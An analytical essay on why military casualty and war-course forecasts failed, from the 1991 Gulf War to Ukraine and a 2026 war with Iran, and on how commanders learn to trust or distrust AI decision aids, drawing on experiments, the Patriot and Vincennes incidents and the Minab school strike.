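Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, tried to forecast American deaths in a war he expected to differ from the last one. In Brookings' *War Against Saddam's Regime*, the text of his 2002 testimony to Congress, he argued that the Gulf War of 1991 was a poor guide because Iraq had learned how vulnerable an army in the desert was to American aircraft and would probably fight in its cities. He therefore looked to two smaller operations with urban fighting, the invasion of Panama in 1989 and the battle in Mogadishu in 1993, and forecast between 100 and 5,000 American deaths.

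About 140 Americans had died when President Bush declared major combat over on 1 May 2003. That was within the predicted range, but the top of the range was fifty times the bottom, so the result was likely to fall inside it. O'Hanlon also correctly warned that ethnic rivalries could turn violent and that the occupation would need a very large force. But he saw little chance of combat lasting for years, and the insurgency that followed killed more than 4,000 Americans, many of them in the cities. He had expected the enemy to fight in the cities, but not to keep fighting there after losing control of the country.

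### The Gulf War of 1991

The war O'Hanlon set aside had surprised nearly everyone who forecast it. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and over the following months analysts published estimates of U.S. casualties in a war to drive the Iraqis out. Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* explains that scholars largely used models and databases built to compare NATO with the Warsaw Pact. The table gives the main forecasts. Dupuy's own figures are from the Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016), and the rest are from its *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016).

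| Forecaster | Method | US killed | US killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command medical staff, December 1990 | Not public | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Barry Posen, November 1990 | Loss rates in Normandy in 1944 and in Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973 | 1,000 in the lower case | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, December 1990 | A combat model | 1,049 to 4,136 | 3,000 to 16,000 |
| Trevor Dupuy, January 1991, for an attack that encircled the Iraqis | Combat models and past loss rates | 1,319 to 1,529 | 6,853 to 8,053 |
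| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Judgement of the two armies' quality | Under 1,000 | – |
| Actual result | | 148 | 615 |

In the 1991 Gulf War, the Coalition bombed for 38 days and then won on the ground in about 100 hours. All the forecasters had correctly expected a fairly short war and an American victory, but apart from Mearsheimer's upper limit, their casualty figures were several times too high. Dupuy published estimates for five plans, with a margin of 50 per cent either way. Even after subtracting the margin, his lowest figure for any plan with a ground attack was 1,451, more than twice the actual number. Dupuy had a good record. *The Military Option* (Aspin, 1991), a paper by the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, notes that other witnesses called Dupuy's casualty forecast for the Panama invasion extremely accurate.

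Army personnel planners greatly overestimated American losses in the 1991 Gulf War. In mid-February they still expected 20,000 American casualties in the first five days of ground fighting. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (Anderson, 2020) reprints the Army staff manual's loss table, which drew mainly on the First World War and Korea. For a division attacking a fortified zone, the table gives battle losses of 6.3 per cent on the first day and 3.2 per cent on each later day, or about 19 per cent over five days. For 100,000 troops in the attacking divisions, that is about 19,000 casualties. Anderson doesn't show how the planners reached their figure, so the match may be a coincidence, but the old rates easily produce a number of that size.

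Anderson concludes that Dupuy's larger historical database would have served the Army better, and credits him with forecasting 3,337 casualties in 42 days. Dupuy was right about the number of days, but he had expected much less bombing and much more ground fighting. His casualty figure was more than five times too high, and it was only one of many he gave for different plans.

Part of the error came from the inputs. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) compares Dupuy's troop numbers, which he took from public sources, with later official ones. He assumed 480,000 Iraqis against 435,000 Coalition soldiers. By the time of the ground attack, desertion and bombing had left perhaps 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqis against about 540,000 Coalition soldiers. Dupuy admitted in March 1991 that he had also underestimated the effects of bombing, surprise and the Coalition's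 superior quality. With revised assumptions, his model gave just under 500 casualties for the ground war, but he did not publish the details, and a model can be adjusted to fit a result that is already known.

Decisions by commanders also made the early official forecasts wrong. In September 1990 the press reported Pentagon estimates of 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded, which probably assumed that a single Army corps, with Marines, would attack the Iraqi defences head-on. Partly because of concern about casualties, the Bush administration approved General Norman Schwarzkopf's preferred plan, a flanking attack with two corps. A forecast that leads a government to change its plan will look wrong afterwards, although it was useful. The change of plan doesn't explain the error in the February figure, because the new plan was already in place by then.

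### Why the old loss rates failed

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that wrong troop numbers can't explain most of the error. At the Battle of Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size in prepared positions and destroyed its armour in 40 minutes without losing a soldier. The Iraqis there had not simply given up, and Biddle estimates that 600 to 2,000 Iraqi tanks fought back during the ground war. Even the lower figure is more than the number of tanks the German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

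Superior equipment alone doesn't explain the low losses either. US Marines with 1960s tanks also had very few losses. And when American units with modern tanks trained in the Mojave Desert against highly skilled opponents using simulated Soviet tanks, the opponents almost always won.

Biddle argues that advanced weapons made an enemy's mistakes far more damaging. He used a computer reconstruction of the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. In that battle, an American cavalry regiment destroyed a Republican Guard brigade. The Iraqis had parked their vehicles behind piles of sand instead of digging them in, and their forward posts gave no warning. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army reran the simulated battle with these mistakes corrected, or with some of the American technology removed.

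| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

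Thermal sights, which detect heat, let American gunners see Iraqi vehicles through the sandstorm, but only if the vehicles were exposed. Because the coalition controlled the air, Iraqi crews had learned to shelter outside their tanks, which was disastrous only because nobody warned them of a ground attack. The Americans' skill in arriving together also mattered. In a simulation where they arrived strung out, they lost more than 25 vehicles.

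The table shows why rates from earlier wars failed. Without thermal sights, the attacker loses 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis make both mistakes, but 37 more when they have been warned, so no single number describes the sights' effect. A model that adds a fixed bonus for better weapons to a fixed bonus for better troops will therefore be wrong whenever the combination is new, even if each bonus was right in some earlier war.

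The reconstruction covers one battle, and the simulation's rules determine its losses. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, gives more weight to the poor morale of Iraqi soldiers, which fits the mass surrenders of conscripts at the border better than the fighting further back. On either account, the main problem was the loss rates in the models, which forecasters had borrowed from earlier wars. Human errors in counting troops and guessing the plan mattered less.

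Mearsheimer, who used no model, came closest because he judged the difference in quality well. This is some evidence that judgement predicts better than models, though with so many forecasters, one was likely to come close by chance. He too failed to foresee the long air campaign.

Biddle also worried about what planners would learn from the 1991 war. By 1996 the Pentagon was testing weapons and sizing its forces against simulated repeats of it. Forecasters had overestimated losses in 1991 by relying on data from 1944. If they now relied on 1991 and the next enemy made fewer mistakes, they could underestimate losses.

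### Kyiv in 2022

*The Russia-Ukraine War*, a CSIS study by Cohen and O'Brien (2024), recounts how Western intelligence agencies saw signs of a Russian attack on Ukraine from late 2021 and made their conclusions public. Analysts using satellite images and intercepted messages had correctly predicted the kind of war onset that statistical conflict forecasts usually miss.

Many expert forecasts of how Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine would go were badly wrong. Press reports in early February 2022 said that General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. In their *Atlantic* essay *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (2024), Cohen and O'Brien recall that prominent analysts at influential research organisations confidently predicted a Russian victory within weeks. Russian troops reached the suburbs of Kyiv but failed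 to take the city, and they withdrew from northern Ukraine by early April.

The forecast came mostly from expert judgement, informed by comparisons of the two armies' equipment. A simple count of soldiers would have raised doubts, since American officials put the Russian force around Ukraine at up to 190,000, while Ukraine had about 200,000 active troops and many more reservists. Russia had more modern aircraft and missiles, and it had taken Crimea in 2014 almost without a fight. But Ukraine's army had spent the eight years since then fighting in the Donbas, and was no longer the army Russia had faced in Crimea. Biddle had warned in 1996 that assessments based on the number and quality of weapons would misjudge military power because they left out the skill of the people using them.

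Cohen and O'Brien say that analysts overestimated Russia and dismissed the chance of effective Ukrainian resistance, both with remarkable certainty, and they deny that this was a normal error. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replies that it is inherently hard to predict how wars begin, unfold and end.

Wars can be unpredictable and the analysts can still have been too certain. Russia's failure to take Kyiv quickly is weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a 70 per cent chance, since things with a 30 per cent chance happen often, but it is much stronger evidence against a forecast of 98 per cent. If wars are as unpredictable as the reply claims, the analysts should have stated less confidence, which supports the criticism of their certainty. The experts' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looked, because they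 read the same reports and one another's work.

According to Cohen and O'Brien, some analysts had argued for years against giving Ukraine important weapons because Russia would win too quickly for them to matter, and after the invasion some of Ukraine's friends hesitated for similar reasons. A gloomy forecast in 1990 had helped bring about a better plan, but the 2022 forecast of a quick Russian victory reduced the aid that could have prevented the defeat it predicted. The error came almost entirely from human judgment, and if Kyiv had fallen, the experts would have seemed right.

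### How drones changed the war in Ukraine

The war then changed as it went on. In 2022 artillery caused most of the casualties on both sides. By 2025 Ukrainian commanders and Western analysts commonly estimated that drones caused around 70 per cent of them. Neither army publishes figures that would settle the exact share, but there is little doubt that it rose.

A model fitted to the first year would have been wrong by the third, and refitting it to newer data might not have fixed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army fires 5,000 shells a day in the first year and causes 200 casualties, or 0.04 per shell. Two years later it fires 2,500 shells a day, which cause 100 casualties, while its drones cause another 230. The old model predicts 100 casualties, but the army inflicts 330. If an analyst refits the model without adding drones, it attributes all 330 to the shells, at 0.132 each.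 A commander who doubles the number of shells would then expect 330 more casualties and get 100.

Each side also responds to the other's equipment. Radio jamming stopped many drones until both armies began flying drones controlled through a long optical cable, which jamming can't affect. Even a careful record of how often jamming worked in 2023 doesn't show how well it works against these drones. Such data go out of date in months, so an army that uses them needs to keep collecting them and to record the type of drone as well as the result.

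### The war with Iran in 2026

The US and Israeli war on Iran had an obvious precedent, the twelve-day war of June 2025, which ended quickly after Iran responded with restraint.

Reports from different months can suggest that the new war ended in April, in June or not at all. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records the first strikes on 28 February, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a two-week ceasefire agreed on 8 April. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding on 18 June, but it did not hold. Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the United States bombed Iran in return, and on 8 July President Trump called the ceasefire "over" (Mandt, *What has happened between US and Iran since MOU signing?*, 2026). By the next day US forces had completed a second round of strikes, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*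 (2026). Talks had stalled by late August. On 26 November, O'Connor's *Newsweek* analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers using the strait.

The administration has not published a forecast, so outsiders can only infer what it expected. Ewers and Tabatabai, in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, suggest that it may have assumed a result like that of June 2025, or an Iranian response as muted as the one after the United States killed General Qasem Soleimani in 2020. If so, it was forecasting by analogy from one or two cases. They also compare what American specialists on Iran had long assumed with what happened in the first weeks of the war.

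| Assumption before the war | What happened |
|---|---|
| Allied groups abroad would do much of Iran's fighting | Hezbollah fought on a smaller scale than expected, and the Houthis in Yemen waited a month |
| Iran would spare Gulf states it saw as uninvolved, such as Oman | Iran attacked all six Gulf states on the first day |
| Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz only as a last resort | Iran closed it early to its enemies, charged some ships tolls and kept sending out its own oil |
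| The government would survive the loss of its leaders | It did, with Khamenei's son as the new supreme leader |

The specialists were wrong about Iran's choices, which an enemy can change. They expected closing the strait to hurt Iran as much as anyone, because its own oil passes through it. Iran avoided most of that harm by choosing which ships to let through. The specialists were right about institutions that Iran had spent decades building to outlast any one leader.

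Iran may have attacked the Gulf states because its restraint in June 2025 had not prevented another war. But the new war also began with the killing of the supreme leader and threatened the government's survival, and Iran might have responded just as broadly to a similar attack in 2025. With only one earlier war to compare, nobody can tell whether Iran changed its strategy or applied the old one in a worse situation.

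Statistical models and AI systems had little part in the main error. The yearly VIEWS forecast left Iran off its list of the ten deadliest conflicts, but Washington could not have learned from a list of expected deaths how Iran would retaliate. The five language models that Li and colleagues questioned on the first day correctly rated a broader war than that of June 2025 as likely. Ewers and Tabatabai write that American planning for a war with Iran had always accounted for the closure of the strait, but they doubt that the president and his closest advisers took the planners' findings seriously.

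Maven, the software that the armed forces relied on most, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by O'Connor's account, 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems largely worked as programmed, although reports also link AI to the deadly strike on a school in Minab. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nobody had fitted or tested a model that connected the number of targets destroyed with Iran's willingness to accept American terms, so the high count was not evidence that a settlement was near.

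O'Connor reports that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, had told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. A month earlier, Turse (2026) had argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that the United States had achieved none of the president's stated goals. That was a critic's assessment, written a week before the memorandum, but it does not seem too harsh now that fighting has resumed.

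### Patterns that carried over

In this last respect the past was a good guide, since American officers had also run short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan without ending the war. In 1991 some air planners hoped that bombing Saddam Hussein's government would bring it down and lead his army to leave Kuwait, but after 38 days the Coalition still had to send in ground troops. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the war on Iran as another failure of strategic air power, this time assisted by AI. One exception is Serbia, which withdrew from Kosovo in 1999 after 78 days of NATO bombing, though NATO's aim there was limited to one province and threatened the government's survival less directly.

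Better sensors and faster software help an air force find and hit targets, but they do much less to change the decision of a government that expects to lose power if it gives in. A planner in January 2026 could have drawn this lesson from a handful of wars without any model.

Breakthroughs against deep defences have also stayed rare through large changes in weapons. An attacker has to leave cover, cross mines and obstacles under fire, and then bring up fresh troops and supplies faster than the defender can move reserves to the gap. Tanks, aircraft and drones have changed how each side fights, but the attacker still has to take these steps in the same order. In the 1980s Iraqi defences stopped mass attacks by Iranian infantry. In the summer of 2023 Ukrainian brigades with Western tanks attacked several belts of Russian mines and trenches in the south and gained only around ten kilometres at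 the main point of attack. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* measures Russian advances in metres per day.

In his 1996 analysis of the 1991 Gulf War, Biddle argued that new technology would widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little between armies of similar skill. He therefore expected that quick victories with low losses would not become normal. The war in Ukraine has supported that prediction so far, although he based it on the weapons of 1991 and could not have foreseen how many drones the two armies would use.

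The pattern applies only to deep, prepared defences, and forecasters who forgot this in 1990 went wrong. They knew that Iraq's defences had held against Iran, and many expected that attacking them would bring heavy casualties. But in 1991 the Republican Guard's positions had almost no mines, ditches or wire, and the Guard did not know that the Americans were coming. Counting the troops and tanks behind a line is not enough to show whether the defence is deep. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces broke through a sector near Kharkiv that Russia had left thinly held, and advanced dozens of kilometres in a few days.

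## How commanders come to trust or distrust a model

A forecast does little good or harm unless someone relies on it. Commanders should aim for *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy on the task warrants. They may trust it too much because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. They may trust it too little because of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is probably more accurate.

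*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which an officer follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which an officer does nothing because the machine gave no warning. A ministry that ignored Iran in January 2026 because the country was missing from a list of the ten deadliest conflicts would have made an error of omission.

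### Learning from results

People mostly learn how far to trust a tool by using it and seeing what happens. A drone pilot whose software predicts which radio channels will get through enemy jamming finds out on every flight whether the prediction was right. After a few weeks the pilot knows roughly how accurate the software is, and will soon notice if the enemy changes its jammers.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Everyone began with five practice rounds and learned at once whether each answer was right. In later rounds an adviser gave an opinion, and people could keep or change their answer. When the adviser was an AI, people who had failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per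 cent for people with a perfect practice score. Some people with perfect scores may have been confident before the practice, but the difference is consistent with people learning from five immediate results how much help they needed.

People who act on a warning may never learn whether it was right. During the war with Iran, the time it took to get threat intelligence into some American cockpits fell from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with the change, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A pilot who turns away after such a warning may not find out whether there was a missile battery ahead.

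If a model gives a plan a 30 per cent chance of success and the commander drops it, nobody learns whether it would have worked. The only results come from plans the model rated highly. Commanders will therefore eventually find out if the model is too optimistic, but they may never find out that it underrates good plans.

### How many results it takes

Suppose a model claims a 90 per cent chance of success for every plan it recommends, and the true rate is 70 per cent. A staff wants a test that would reject an honest 90 per cent claim at most 5 per cent of the time, and would detect the false one 80 per cent of the time. If *p* is the claimed rate and *q* the true one, the number of results needed is about

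*n* = [(1.645√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842√(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*p* − *q*)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7, the formula gives (0.494 + 0.386) / 0.2 = 4.4. The square of 4.4 is a little over 19, so the staff needs about 20 results. It would stop believing the claim if 15 or fewer of the 20 plans succeeded.

| Claimed chance | True chance | Results needed |
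|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | about 20 |
| 90% | 80% | about 70 |
| 5% | 10% | about 150 |
| 1% | 2% | about 800 |

A general who carried out one major operation a year would need 20 years to collect 20 results. A diplomat watching three countries, each with a claimed 5 per cent chance of war a year, would need 50 years to discover that the true chance was 10 per cent. Both figures assume that results are independent, but 20 attacks in one campaign against the same enemy provide less evidence than 20 independent attacks would.

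The model also has to stay the same, because a track record with one of the language models on GenAI.mil does not carry over to its replacement.

The VIEWS team makes up for having few cases by pooling forecasts for many countries. This helps a foreign ministry, but not a general who wants to know whether a particular river crossing will succeed.

A single success should barely change a commander's view of a model, because it is only 1.3 times as likely if the model's true success rate is 90 per cent as it is if the rate is 70 per cent. But a model with a true rate of 90 per cent will still fail on its first use one time in ten, and commanders may then give up on it. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which a failure made people distrust a system that was normally very reliable.

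### When there are no results to learn from

When people have no results to judge a model by, the most tempting evidence is whether it agrees with them. Suppose a commander believes that her own judgement is right nine times in ten, and that a new model is either good (right 80 per cent of the time) or useless (right half the time). On yes-or-no questions, she would expect a good model to agree with her 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the time, and a useless one 50 per cent. After five agreements in a row, she should multiply her odds that the model is good by about seven.

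That reasoning is sound only if she is as good a judge as she thinks. If she is right only half the time, a good model and a useless one would agree with her equally often, so five agreements are no evidence that the model is good. Some of the Pentagon offices that Davis and Blumenthal criticised chose their combat models in much this way.

Senior commanders seldom use the software themselves, so they rely partly on what others think of it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, notes that people sometimes trust a machine because they have watched others use it, and that leaders' habits shape those of their subordinates. A general can therefore trust a model because the staff uses it, while the staff uses it because the general seems to trust it, without anyone having checked it.

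### The Nellis trial

Trust can also spread from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. A 2025 trial of AI planning tools, run by the Nellis-based Shadow Operations Center, shows how this could happen. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven teams of developers, six of them from industry. The task was to draft courses of action, such as how a bomber could reach its target and which tankers, jamming and reconnaissance it would need.

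The best software produced its plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

Richards and Arrington caution that the 97 per cent came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written material before running its software, and that the trial was a two-week sprint, well short of a full deployment. The comparison is also between the best machine and typical human performance. Weather played little part, because the simulation could not fully include it and organisers announced closed airfields and delays by hand.

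Even so, the result is probably good evidence for the task the software performed. "Viable" here means roughly that a plan could work with the fuel and forces available, which an experienced officer can check. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, was sceptical at first but came to trust the software more after seeing that some of its plans were "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. She based that trust on her own judgement of the plans, which is how calibrated trust ought to develop.

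The same software might later attach a probability to each plan, such as a 75 per cent chance that the enemy will abandon its position. This estimate appears beside routes and fuel loads that have nearly always been right. An operator who has checked hundreds of fuel loads has no experience with such predictions, but may well believe them because the rest of the output has been so accurate.

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether trust spreads this way inside a headquarters. Horowitz and Kahn came close, finding that people's opinion of AI in general, measured with statements such as "artificial intelligence is exciting", predicted how often they followed a program that identified aircraft. Describing the program as extensively tested made little difference among people with a low opinion of AI.

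Trust in a model can become misplaced when conditions change, even if the task stays the same. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software may have improved since, but an analyst who learned to rely on it in clear weather would have relied on it far too much in fog.

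### Experiments on the public and on cadets

Most research on military trust in AI measures how much people rely on advice about a single target. In the main part of their experiment, Horowitz and Kahn gave people seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They varied whether advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

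People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers on an AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight aversion to AI among beginners, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

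The rate of switching can't establish this by itself, because the advice was right only about half the time, and correcting a mistake and abandoning a right answer both counted as switching. People with poor practice scores provide better evidence. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches were corrections, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to find the answer, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. When only rounds in which the AI was wrong were counted, and the results were adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes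 to AI, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, which was sensible. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or a machine.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The two groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar. They got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets got 77 per cent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores partly corrects for this, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

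The same study reports high algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are almost certainly too high. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round used an AI adviser, so there were about 524 easier rounds with an AI adviser. The published total is 516, so it seems to include all of these, even those in which the adviser agreed with the cadet.

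About half of those 516 rounds had correct advice, so the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets turned down correct advice nearly nine times in ten, even though they were good at the task. More likely, many of them had already given the right answer and kept it. The experiment shows that cadets rarely followed bad advice, but it is weak evidence that they refused good advice.

### Serving officers and soldiers

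Lushenko surveyed a more senior group, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the Army had adopted a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the system's precision, its independence from human control, the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and the rules governing the system. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

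| Feature of the AI system | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision offered | 0.59 |
| Shared control between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust in the technology most. Their trust did not vary noticeably with which other country had adopted it, or with whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI was a big part of the future.

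These officers clearly don't accept machines uncritically, but the survey gave them the system's precision and the number of civilians killed, which a commander lacks. In a real headquarters, someone first has to work out the precision from the results counted earlier. The survey also recorded what officers said about trust, and Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve such systems without trusting them.

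*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of an AI military targeting system in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

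The researchers call this preference for human advice algorithm aversion, and they found no sign of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limits. Preferring a human source is a mistake only if the software is at least as accurate, and approving fewer strikes that endanger civilians may be wise. Closing the gap in trust isn't always good either, because an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or overly demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

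Soldiers may also ignore a model. In 2024 researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra asked people to decide whether to shoot in simulated battles, using software that labels what is on the screen. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* notes that many people expect such labels to reduce mistakes, but that there is little evidence they do. The researchers came to doubt that soldiers pay much attention to such tools, though both supporters and critics commonly assume they do.

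The Israeli result seems to conflict with reports from Gaza. In a passage quoted by a reader in a comment below Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study mentions reports that some operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong on this point, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, both findings can be true. A soldier who distrusts a machine in an experiment may still follow it in a war because, under the unit's rules, its output counts as good enough.

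### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS Vincennes

Such rules mattered in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its crew of two. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated system. Units also routinely left the system on its automatic settings.

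The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. Its rules for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq had. The crew had trained mainly on general threats, not on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's own identification signal had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had less chance of getting a second opinion than Petrov, who could wait to see whether radars confirmed the warning.

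The Patriot's settings suited a war with many enemy missiles, but this war had few. A Pentagon advisory panel later counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine ballistic missiles engaged by Patriots. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 flights but also one for every four or five enemy missiles they engaged. The crews' trust in the system might have been reasonable under a heavy missile attack, but it was far too high when friendly aircraft so greatly outnumbered enemy missiles.

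The opposite mistake, rejecting a system that was right, killed many more people. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, carrying 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's recorded data showed it climbing. The Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship a year earlier. The crew expected an attack, and that expectation outweighed what their instruments showed.

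More accurate machines might not have fixed the crews' trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator who has never caught a mistake has little reason to keep looking for one. But 100 correct outputs in a row are compatible, by the rule of three, with an error rate of almost 3 per cent, which would mean nearly 400 mistakes among the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the war with Iran.

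### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 100 schoolchildren, according to an Associated Press investigation described in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Critics soon cited the strike as a case of soldiers trusting AI too much, but most of the evidence so far points to an old database entry.

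The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Two sources told Reuters (2026) the same about the data. A US official and another person confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to the American military.

Just Security explains how the data went out of date. The building was part of a military base until some time between 2013 and 2016, when it was fenced off from the base and workers took down the watchtowers. The school opened three public entrances and had a sports field painted on the asphalt. By 2026, public satellite images showed that the building was a school. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still listed it as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command reportedly drew up the coordinates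 from those records without checking them against newer images.

A more serious claim followed in July, when three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence had gone unheeded (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither released them nor accepted responsibility.

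In September Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal inquiry into the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), a Persian summary from the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, says the inquiry blamed a series of failures, including old information that still classed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV, adds that American officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. Press TV has an obvious interest in the story, but it attributes this claim to officials involved in the inquiry.

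Several news organisations reported from their own sources that an American missile hit the school and that the records were out of date, so both are close to certain. The claims about skipped checks and ignored warnings are plausible, but they rest on anonymous officials and an inquiry that outsiders have not been able to read.

The evidence that AI chose the target is even weaker. Contrary to early reports, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. Maven, which American forces used throughout the campaign, may have passed the faulty record along more quickly, but that would not make it the source of the error. Software that compared old records with new images might have caught it.

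The mistake in Minab also differed from a bad forecast. It was about what a building was on the day of the strike, which somebody could have checked with a recent photograph, but no photograph would have shown whether Iran was about to close the Strait of Hormuz. The strike is therefore poor evidence about models that predict the course of wars, and much better evidence of how an organisation comes to rely on a record that is usually right.

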